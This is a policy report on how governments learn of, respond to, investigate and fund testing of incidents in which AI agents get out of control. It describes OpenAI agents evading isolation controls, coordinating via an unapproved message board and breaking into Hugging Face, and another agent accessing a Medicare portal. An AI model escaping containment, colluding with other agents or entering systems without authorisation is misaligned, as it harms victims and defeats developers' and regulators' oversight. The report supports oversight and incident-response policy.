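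The announcement created no duty to report. It did not define a near miss, set a deadline or name the body that would receive reports. The government plans to work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and affected operators.

The choice of bill could limit what the government learns. If only hospitals, utilities and their suppliers have to report, the government may learn about agents that get into their systems but not about attempts that fail unnoticed. To learn about those attempts, it would have to extend the duty to AI developers, many of which are outside the UK.

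### What happens to a report

In California, the Cybersecurity Integration Center, part of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), runs the portal for reporting AI incidents. Members of the public can use it too, so the pump maker could report the break-in even though the developer did not have to. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. It does not say how many people do this work or how many reports it has received.

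The office or the Attorney General can pass a report to the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first give serious weight to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The law does not mention foreign governments or the victim, so an EU supplier could not rely on California to notify it.

The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but from 1 January 2027 the office must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information. The annual report may not contain much, because few incidents meet the threshold and even a brief description could identify the company involved, given how few develop frontier models.

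CISA uses reports to find connections between attacks and warn likely targets. On 9 November it introduced a more detailed form, which covers malware, hacking techniques, social engineering and insiders, according to MeriTalk. CISA also asks organisations to describe what they saw using terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, so that it can compare cases. A supplier could describe the agent's use of a stolen password in these terms, but might not know that an AI agent was responsible. Federal civilian agencies already have to report incidents, while companies can choose whether to use the form.

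CIRCIA would greatly increase the number of reports. CISA estimated that it could receive at least 210,000 by 2033, or about 80 a day over the seven years from 2027. Morrison Foerster expects far more in *CISA’s Very Broad Proposed Rule for “Critical Infrastructure” Entities*. CISA has lost a third of its staff, so it would need software to sort most of the reports, and an unusual one about an agent could easily look unimportant beside one about a ransomware attack.

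In the EU, a national response team that receives a NIS2 warning should reply within 24 hours if possible, with advice if the organisation asks for it. If the incident affects other member states, the national authorities inform them and ENISA. They also send ENISA anonymised summaries every three months, including voluntary reports of near misses. The AI Office must protect trade secrets in the reports it receives from developers. Neither ENISA nor the AI Office appears to have published a count of incidents caused by AI agents.

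### Is it worth asking for more reports?

California's law is meant to give the state evidence about AI risks before it writes stricter rules. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that the state still has to ensure it receives enough information on serious incidents. They expect incidents in which models gain unauthorised access to become more frequent. If the developer in the pump maker's case had reported the break-in, officials could have warned other developers to look for the same behaviour. With several such reports, they could also have judged whether the problem was limited to one company or affected the whole industry.

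Companies object that they already report the same event too many times. Besides CIRCIA and the SEC rule, US defence contractors face a 72-hour deadline for reporting cyber incidents to the Department of War, according to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*. Fein and colleagues write that several participants at CISA's June meetings warned that the proposed definition of an incident would flood the agency with low-value reports.

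CIRCIA has an exception for companies that must send another federal agency substantially similar information on a similar schedule. It applies only if CISA and that agency have an agreement to share reports, and the proposed rule did not identify any existing duty that would qualify. The exception would not cover a report to California, because it is limited to federal agencies. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Companies cannot check this until the final rule is published.

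The complaint about duplicate reports is strongest for hospitals, banks and their suppliers, which may have to report one break-in to several authorities. It is much weaker for AI developers. In the pump maker's case, the developer had to file at most two reports, one in the EU and one in California, and perhaps none. A new duty to report break-ins by the developer's agents would therefore duplicate little.

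Developers have a better argument about legal exposure. A report describing how an agent got out of its test environment could help the supplier sue the developer. It could also show that the developer broke its own safety framework, for which California's Attorney General can seek a penalty. CIRCIA addresses a similar fear by exempting reports from freedom of information requests, preserving legal privilege and preventing regulators from basing enforcement on a report's contents. SB 53 keeps reports out of public records but does not prevent the state from using them against the developer.

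Incident reports also have to be protected from hackers. Participants at CISA's meetings pointed out that a large collection of reports would describe many companies' systems and their unfixed weaknesses.

To encourage candour, the United States lets pilots report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes identifying details. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Anonymity would be harder in AI because there are so few frontier developers, and a waiver could protect a company that had been careless. An AI scheme could limit that risk by refusing the waiver when an agent has entered someone else's system, while still collecting reports of failed attempts.

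## Who responds when an AI agent gets out of control?

So far, companies have handled most of the response. In two cases in 2026, OpenAI's agents entered other organisations' systems, and OpenAI had the best records of what the agents had done and the means to stop them. No public body clearly had the power to order OpenAI to stop the agents immediately. The UK has promised £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to deal with such incidents, but it does not appear to have said who will host the unit, what powers the unit will have or when it will start.

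### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with some safeguards reduced. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The model most responsible was one that OpenAI used only internally.

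OpenAI's technical report and press accounts give this sequence:

- May: Agents in OpenAI's research environment begin to show the behaviour that later leads to the break-in, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.
- The weeks before the breach: OpenAI fails to act on several signs that its models are breaking out of their test environments, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports.
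- 11–13 July: The agents attack Hugging Face.
- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the intrusion.
- 20 July: OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them.
- 21 July: OpenAI publishes its first statement.
- 26 August: OpenAI and outside reviewers publish their reports.

Hugging Face had already protected itself by the time OpenAI offered help. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials after an internal investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked them, which is how OpenAI learned that it was responsible for the attack.

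Private organisations also carried out the investigations. OpenAI (2026) says it brought in the security company CrowdStrike, and Hugging Face used outside forensic specialists. OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study risks from AI, to examine how the agents had behaved. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain that three researchers from the two groups worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days.

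OpenAI limited this review to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). The reviewers' 91-page report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did that week, but it cannot settle why OpenAI missed the earlier warnings. Redactions were a smaller problem, since the reviewers state that they point out every case where OpenAI removed something important to their conclusions.

Public bodies had little authority over any of this in July. CISA could offer to help either company but could not give them orders. Criminal investigators could have sought a warrant if they suspected a crime. The European Commission's enforcement powers over model developers began on 2 August, almost three weeks after the attack.

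### The Medicare portal

The second case took much longer to come to light. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* describes the target as a government health statistics website and reports that the model bypassed safeguards during training.

OpenAI found the June access in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September. The government learned of it 10 to 15 weeks after it happened, and at least ten days and perhaps more than five weeks after OpenAI did.

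By September there was probably no active agent left to stop. The government controlled the portal, so it could check what the agent had reached and change the portal's security, but it had no comparable control over OpenAI. Australia's AI Safety Institute has no statutory powers, and police would have needed OpenAI's cooperation or help from the American authorities to get the company's records.

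The review by METR and Redwood could not fill the gap because it covered only events from 7 July onward. No comparable outside report on the Medicare case appears to have followed.

| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Public authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Hugging Face found the intrusion; OpenAI later traced it to its agents | OpenAI, in August | The Australian government could monitor its own portal, but not OpenAI's network |
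| Warning | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face after its internal investigation | OpenAI told the government on 10 September | California decided that the Hugging Face case did not meet its reporting threshold |
| Containment | Hugging Face revoked credentials; OpenAI contained its agents | OpenAI controlled the agent; the government controlled the portal | No clear power to order OpenAI to stop its agents |
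| Investigation | Both companies, their contractors and the reviewers OpenAI invited | OpenAI, then presumably the government | Police, if they suspected a crime; the European Commission from 2 August |

### How an agent differs from a human attacker

When a person breaks into a network, responders usually have to work out what happened from the victim's records. When an AI agent does it, the developer may have a log of every step, including text in which the agent worked out what to do next. If the victim's server recorded only a valid login, the developer's log might show where the agent found the password and what it was trying to achieve. The developer can also run the same model again to see whether it repeats the behaviour.

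This is a great advantage if the developer cooperates. But the developer may have been careless itself, so it has reasons to choose which records outsiders see and which weeks they examine. A public investigator with a right to the logs could make those choices instead, and in the Hugging Face case it could have started in May.

An attack is harder for the victim to contain when many agents take part. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unapproved message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. If Hugging Face had blocked one agent, hundreds of others could have continued. The developer can contain the agents more easily because it can end the whole test. Outside help, such as the contractors in the EU's Cybersecurity Reserve, usually starts with the victim's systems.

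Stopping every copy of an agent is more disruptive once it is on sale. Suppose 5,000 companies use the invoice agent, and at 20 of them it has entered suppliers' servers. A complete shutdown would also interrupt work at the other 4,980. A narrower response might stop the agent from logging in to outside servers but still let it read invoices. Only someone who understands how the agent works can judge whether that would be enough, so responders again depend on the developer.

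There may also be nobody to prosecute. OpenAI said its models acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem" and without malicious intent, according to Fortune (2026). An AI model cannot stand trial, and computer-crime laws generally require a person to have intended the unauthorised access. Prosecutors might have a case against an employee who knew an agent was breaking in and let it continue. Otherwise the victim would probably have to sue the developer, which could bring compensation but would come far too late to contain the incident.

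Even when no criminal is involved, the model's behavior can be a cause alongside weak security. OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, CyberScoop reports. Better isolation might keep the next model inside its test environment, but it would not change how the model behaves when a customer gives it internet access. A full response may therefore include retraining or withdrawing the model.

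### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state pensions and benefits, detected a cyberattack on the night of 26 November 2026. It took down a range of online services as a precaution and kept making payments. It worked with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre to investigate, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026).

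Ministers call the cyberattack on the British government deliberate and "AI-enabled". Prime Minister Andy Burnham based this on the speed and nature of the activity, but did not say whether human hackers had used AI tools or an agent had carried out the attack itself (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). The government has not named a suspect or the agency that made the assessment. The attack is therefore not evidence that an agent escaped its developer's control, and the claim that AI was involved is still an early judgement.

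If people were behind it, the public bodies had a more familiar job. They could disconnect the department's systems, study its logs, restore services and look for someone to prosecute. The attackers had good reason to hide their own records. If they used a model hosted by an AI company, investigators could also ask the company to close the account. This would not be possible if the attackers ran an open model on their own machines.

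The NCSC has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* explains that attackers are combining AI models with ordinary hacking tools, so that the models can plan steps, read the results and try again. These attacks are faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploit the same kinds of weaknesses as before, so the usual defences, such as installing updates, are still useful.

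After the attack, Burnham ordered an urgent investigation and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. He needed no new powers for either, because both concern the government's own systems.

### Three British sums without dates

In the October 2026 Budget, the government announced three sums for agents and cyber defence, which are still subject to Parliament's annual votes.

| Measure | Sum announced | Host | Purpose | Years covered |
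|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Not stated | Investigate and respond to incidents with rogue agents | Not stated |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | NCSC | Use AI tools to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy | Not stated |
| National Cyber Shield, first phase | £60 million | NCSC has a leading role | Develop AI agents that defend networks | Not stated |

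The unit is the only one of the three whose main job would be to respond when an agent gets out of control, but it is also the least documented. Professional Security, a trade publication, reports the £40 million and the unit's purpose. HM Treasury did not mention the unit when it announced the AI package four days before the Budget. The trade association techUK left it out of its breakdown of the package in *Budget Bytes*, where the listed security items add up to £415 million without it.

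It is also unclear whether the £40 million is part of the £154 million that the Budget assigned to strengthening cyber defences. If the £154 million covers the vulnerability centre and the Cyber Shield in full, only £24 million is left, so at least part of the unit's money must come from elsewhere. The unit's annual budget is also unknown because no funding period is given.

What the unit can do will depend largely on which agency hosts it. At the NCSC, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, it would have experienced incident responders but no regulatory power over developers. At the AI Security Institute, it would have people who know how models behave, but it would also rely on developers granting access voluntarily. At the National Crime Agency, it could use police powers, but only if it suspected a crime. None of the three could order OpenAI to hand over its logs just because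 an agent had misbehaved, and a Budget alone cannot create that power.

The unit would also have to share the work with several other bodies. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the NCSC, the AI Security Institute and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport would "develop robust ways" to respond to and contain agent incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, leads a separate programme on cyber defence. A central Cyber Unit, which the government announced in January, is meant to coordinate incident response across departments. The Cabinet Office warns that a major agent incident could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments plan for. Even an hour spent deciding who is in charge could therefore allow more damage.

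The vulnerability centre and the Cyber Shield would mainly help potential victims. Government pilots have used AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in public systems, and the government's monitoring service has helped cut the average repair time from 50 days to eight. The Shield is meant to go further by letting defensive agents find and repair flaws at machine speed. Jarvis set out this aim in April, according to Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats*. The Shield's £60 million includes a £25 million fund for British companies working on AI and cybersecurity.

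Both projects could make it harder for an escaped agent to get into a British hospital, but neither would help the hospital find out whose agent it was or get the developer to stop it. The Shield would also put more agents on important networks, and someone would have to be able to stop those too. The Treasury plans to explore a regulatory sandbox in which companies could try defensive agents like these under supervision.

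### What the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could change

The Bill, now before Parliament, would update the 2018 security rules for essential services such as electricity. Computer Weekly's *UK government to spend £210m on public sector cyber resilience* reports that the Bill would also cover data centres, under the communications regulator Ofcom, and large companies that run other organisations' IT, under the Information Commissioner's Office. AI model developers are not on that list, although one that ran its own data centre in Britain could be covered by the data centre rules.

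Narayan has promised amendments on loss of control. He wants serious incidents and near misses to be reported, and he wants to ensure that serious AI incidents "can be properly reviewed". The details are still open. A right to review an incident at a hospital would give investigators the hospital's records. Extending that right to the developer would also give them the agent's log and perhaps access to the model.

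The version of the Bill that ministers introduced in November 2025 would also let them direct regulated organisations to act when a cyber threat endangers national security. Ministers could, for example, require a water company to isolate a system running an AI agent. They might also be able to use this power on a British data centre where the agent ran, but could not easily use it on a developer in California that ran the agent on American servers.

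In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the minister compares the present with 1833, when Parliament created a factory inspectorate with four inspectors because earlier laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The AI Security Institute starts with far more people, including over a hundred technical experts. But the factory inspectors had a legal right to enter mills, and the institute has no equivalent right to enter AI companies.

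### An American board that could investigate but not regulate

The ROOT CAUSE Act, a pending House bill from November 2026, would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board at CISA. Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, sponsored it with Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat. According to ExecutiveGov, the board would determine what caused major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI, and recommend ways to prevent their recurrence. Its members would have to approve each investigation by a majority vote.

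The board could not regulate or enforce rules. Its findings could not make anyone civilly or criminally liable, which may encourage engineers to speak openly. The board could still be influential without these powers. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, cannot regulate airlines either, but its recommendations are influential because its investigations are thorough.

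However, the transportation board can subpoena evidence. Descriptions of the ROOT CAUSE Act don't mention this power, and without it the new board might depend on a developer's permission, much as METR and Redwood did. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. A company might agree to interviews but refuse access to its training data, which is among its most valuable secrets.

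A permanent board would still improve on the arrangements of July 2026. It would publish its criteria for choosing cases and answer to Congress, and OpenAI would have more trouble limiting it to one week. But CISA, which has lost about a third of its staff, would have to find people to support the board. The board would also only explain incidents afterward, not contain them.

### Can anyone order a developer to shut an agent down?

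Several public bodies can stop particular uses of an agent, but none has a tested power to make a developer immediately stop an agent everywhere it is running.

| Public body | What it can stop | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | The sale of a general-purpose model in the EU | It has to follow a procedure, and its power over unreleased models is disputed |
| CISA | Software on US civilian federal networks | It cannot give orders to the developer |
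| US Commerce Department | Exports of a model | Export controls do not switch off a model that a developer runs at home |
| Financial regulators | A bank's use of an agent | They regulate the bank, and usually not the developer |
| UK ministers, under the pending Bill | Systems at regulated organisations, if national security is at risk | Parliament has not passed the Bill, and most developers are abroad |

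The Commission comes closest, but its power to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled is meant for models on the market. The model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion was for internal use, so OpenAI could have argued there was nothing to withdraw. The attack also lasted three days, less time than the Commission would normally give a company to answer questions.

CISA can act faster, but its power is narrower. In December 2020 it ordered federal agencies to disconnect certain SolarWinds software products that hackers had compromised. It could probably order them to disconnect a dangerous AI agent too. The inventory and shutdown controls in the AI INSIGHT Act would help agencies carry out such an order. Britain's NCSC urges organisations to keep the ability to shut down their agents, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026), but it cannot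 make them do so.

A victim could ask a court for an injunction against the developer, but would first have to know whose agent it was. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion into its systems four days before OpenAI worked out whose agent was behind it.

For now, the decision to stop an agent usually rests with the company that runs it. Companies sometimes slow down voluntarily. WSOC-TV reports that on 30 November Dario Amodei said Anthropic was delaying the next stage of work on its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety. But a company may also decide to continue because of its customers or competitors.

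Officials with the legal power to order a shutdown could act on a false alarm and halt the work of every company that uses the agent. They would also need the developer's logs to know which agents to stop, so the power would be of little use without a right to information. A law could limit the damage by letting an authority order a short suspension of a particular function, such as logging in to outside servers, and requiring a court to approve anything longer.

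The order would also have to be technically possible. Richard Wainwright of the software company Okta wants the British government to consider kill switches in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill because "everyone wants a 'big red button'" for rogue agents. California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to build in the ability to shut them down completely. Developers could not shut down copies outside their control, such as downloads of an open model. To stop agents built with those copies, an authority would have to find each operator or the data centre hosting the agent.

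## Are the budgets large enough for the work?

In the United States, the budget for testing AI models is too small. CAISSI gets $10 million a year, while the President has requested $27 million for it and a detailed outside estimate comes to $84 million. The British institute has more than eight times as much as CAISSI. ENISA and the European AI Office are harder to judge, because neither has published a list of agent tests to compare with its budget. Some of the problems of 2026 came from lost access and political decisions, and more money would not have solved those.

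### The budgets in dollars

The table converts pounds at $1.34, the rate implied by Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which gives £120 million as $161 million. The other rates, $1.15 per euro and $0.70 per Canadian or Australian dollar, are assumed round figures. Where a government announced a multi-year sum, the table shows the annual average.

| Body | Period | Status | Annual sum | Expressly for AI agents |
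|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Fiscal 2026 | Enacted | $10 million | |
| CAISSI | Fiscal 2027 | Requested | $27 million | |
| UK AI Security Institute | 2025/26 | Allocated | $88 million (£66 million) | |
| UK AI Security Institute, extra money | Not stated | Announced | Unknown; $161 million in total | |
| UK National Agentic Security Unit | Not stated | Announced | Unknown; $54 million (£40 million) in total | All of it |
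| Canadian institute | Five years | Committed | $7 million (C$10 million) | |
| Australian institute | 2025–26 to 2028–29 | Allocated | $5 million (A$7.5 million) | |
| ENISA, regular budget | 2026 | Enacted | $31 million (€27.2 million) | |
| CISA | Fiscal 2026 | Enacted | $2.6 billion | |
| CISA | Fiscal 2027 | Requested | About $2.5 billion | |
| CISA, House bill | Fiscal 2027 | Proposed | $2.35 billion | |
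| CISA, Senate bill | Fiscal 2027 | Proposed | $2.68 billion | |

A blank in the last column means no earmark is known, but staff may still spend much of their time on agents. The table omits the AI Office and the financial regulators because no separate figure for their work in this area has been published.

The only earmarked money is for incident response. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also lists £60 million for Britain's Cyber Shield, but that money is for building agents that defend networks.

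The Senate's proposal for CISA includes at least $5 million for AI-enabled security testing, which is not limited to agents. Its share of the agency's proposed budget is:

$5 million ÷ $2,680 million = 0.0019, or about 0.2 percent

That small share would still equal half of CAISSI's entire 2026 allocation. None of the American figures for fiscal 2027 is final. The government's current funding runs out on 11 December, and Congress may pass another stopgap instead of the full bills, according to Neenan (2026) in *Senate GOP Appropriators Would Provide $40 Million for ReConnect in 2027*.

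### What makes an agent expensive to test

To test the invoice agent, engineers first have to build a mock office with a mailbox, a supplier's server, an old password and a way to record every step. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, expects such tests to last many years before they need major updates. That seems optimistic for agents, because a task that is hard for one model may be easy for the next.

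The testers then have to repeat each task many times. If an agent misuses the password in 5 percent of runs, a test of 20 runs has a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) of missing the misuse. With 60 runs, the chance falls to about 5 percent.

The computing cost of a run depends mostly on how long the agent works. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor et al., 2025) reports 21,730 agent runs on nine public benchmarks for about $40,000, or less than $2 a run. In METR's *RE-Bench* (2024), which tests agents on AI research tasks, an eight-hour run cost about $123. METR also paid human experts about $1,855 per attempt to compare them with the agents. At that rate, its 71 human attempts would have cost about $130,000. These figures exclude the salaries of the people who designed the tests.

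Reading the results also takes time, because a model can take a harmful step and still give a harmless final answer. IFP warns that evaluators may have to search through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning.

Tests that use classified information also need secure rooms, isolated computers and staff with clearances. IFP does not price these separately and expects other departments to share the work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

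Specialist pay is probably the largest cost. IFP assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025, or about $350,000 per person with overheads. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised $555,000 plus shares for a head of preparedness to lead its work on severe risks. This was one senior job, so the usual pay gap may be smaller. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, acknowledged the problem at a House hearing in July, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). He wants the centre to recruit people for "tours of duty", which would let engineers accept lower pay for a few years without giving up a career in industry.

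### What $84 million would buy

IFP based its estimate on the tasks the Trump administration gave the centre in 2025, interviews with people at evaluation organisations, and staffing levels at similar bodies.

| Work | Annual cost | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million | Hiring researchers, running hackathons |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | Tests for weapons risks and hidden backdoors |
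| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million | Regular tests of American and foreign models |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million | International standards, incident response |
| Support staff, overheads, contracts and computing | About $32 million | The remainder of the estimate |
| Total | Up to $84 million | |

The first four items come to $52 million, enough for about 150 people at $350,000 each. Computing accounts for only $5 million to $6 million of the total, because IFP sets it at 8 percent of staff and overhead costs.

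IFP also estimated that a limited centre would cost $26 million, close to the President's request. IFP thought this centre could run basic tests for the most serious risks, but would have little capacity for international work and could not add AI incidents to industry standards. But CAISSI helped issue its incident practices in October on a smaller budget, so IFP may have underestimated what a small team can do with help from other agencies, although voluntary practices are easier to produce than a full standard.

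The estimate also explains the $15 million "operating budget". IFP added the $10 million appropriation to half of a $10 million federal technology fund loan, which covered fiscal 2025 and 2026. If nothing has replaced the loan, the centre's resources fell by a third in October.

IFP's estimate of $850 million a year for a US centre with the same share of government spending as Britain's looks doubtful. Britain's £66 million is about 0.005 percent of its roughly £1.3 trillion in public spending, and the same share of about $7 trillion in US federal spending is about $350 million. IFP may have used a larger British budget or a narrower measure of government spending.

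Congress could provide the extra money directly, or the Commerce Department could move it from elsewhere in NIST. The House draft already cuts funding for NIST's laboratories, to $725 million according to Gates and Szakal. Raising the centre's budget from $10 million to $84 million would take about a tenth of that.

In a joint letter in April, ARI and its co-signatories asked House appropriators for more money for NIST's AI work, including the centre, but did not specify an amount. The software company Workday and a software trade association also signed, so the request came partly from the industry. Congressman Jay Obernolte was more specific, telling Kratsios that the centre would need "closer to $100 million a year", and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, said she would have backed his withdrawn amendment, according to FedScoop.

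### Would more money help?

The events of September support the objection that money does not secure access to models. The British institute lost early access to American models despite its larger budget, and government lobbying restored it. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the institute has since tested models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. CISA has a far larger budget than the institute, but it did not have Anthropic's Mythos weeks after the model's release.

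The extra £120 million will not change this by itself. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, complained that the government's October plans included "no new regulatory power" and no obligation on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. But money affects how much a tester can learn once it has a model. Under the June executive order, the US government can get a model for at most 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, so a small team might have to drop some tests or run each only a few times.

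The $40,000 benchmark study suggests that private evaluators may be able to do some of the work more cheaply. IFP accepts that industry already excels at testing general capabilities, and its plan assigns few government staff to that task. But ABC News points out that AI companies can limit private evaluators' access and ignore their findings. Josh Gottheimer also has doubts about these evaluators' capacity and security clearances, though his view calls for some caution because he sponsors a bill that would give the work to the NSA.

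Outside testing can also go wrong. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* (2026) reports that the Israeli company Irregular was evaluating the agents in several of the year's escapes, and that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. If an agent escapes during a low-cost test, other people may face large costs. Governments could reasonably leave routine benchmarks to private firms and spend their own money on tests that need classified information or dangerous biological knowledge.

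US federal agencies risk duplicating each other's work. The June order told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified benchmark, while CAISSI leads unclassified tests. Some of CAISSI's work also overlaps with another NIST laboratory's. If two agencies each build the same mock network, taxpayers pay for it twice. Running the same test twice is less wasteful, because different teams can get different results from the same agent. Agencies could therefore share the cost of building tasks and still check each other's findings. Nobody appears to have measured the current overlap.

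The last objection is that larger budgets invite political control or industry influence. A small budget has not protected CAISI from political control. The White House drew the centre's staff closer while the centre was receiving $10 million a year. In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, raised reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its test findings, an instruction that more money would not have lifted. He asked the White House to let the centre publish where possible.

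Industry influence depends more on where the money comes from. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support, and it may want a competent tester or a friendly one. If Congress appropriates the money, OpenAI gains no direct leverage over the centre. IFP also supports a bill to create a NIST Foundation, through which companies and charities could fund some of the agency's work. Company funding would be riskier for a body that tests those companies' products. Britain's biosecurity initiative will combine £165 million of public money with model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to techUK.

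### Starting from a list of tests

AI companies spend far more than almost any public body, but much of that money pays for computers that train models and serve customers, and a tester does not have to train the model again. ABC News compares AI testing with the US government's crash tests, whose cost depends on how many cars the government crashes and has little to do with what carmakers spend on factories. Company spending still matters indirectly, because it raises the salaries public bodies compete with and can lead to more models to test.

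A better budget would start from the tests a government wants. Suppose an office has to test 12 models a year, the number of reports NIST hopes to publish annually by 2029. Each model attempts 100 tasks, including the password test, 60 times each. The prices come from METR and the staff costs from IFP, while the other quantities are invented.

| Item | Calculation | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|
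| Running the tests | 12 models × 100 tasks × 60 runs × $123 | $8.9 million |
| Building the tasks | 100 tasks, each taking one person a month | $2.9 million |
| Human attempts for comparison | 100 tasks × 3 attempts × $1,855 | $0.6 million |
| Reading the records | One run in 20, for an hour each; two staff | $0.7 million |
| Secure facilities and management | No published price | |
| Total without the last item | | About $13 million |

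Legislators could then see that cutting 60 runs to 20 would save about $6 million but leave the office with a more than one-in-three chance of missing a fault that appears in 5% of runs. They could also see why costs might rise even if the list stayed the same. If agents took on tasks ten times as long and computing prices did not fall, the runs alone would cost about $89 million a year, more than IFP's estimate for the whole centre.
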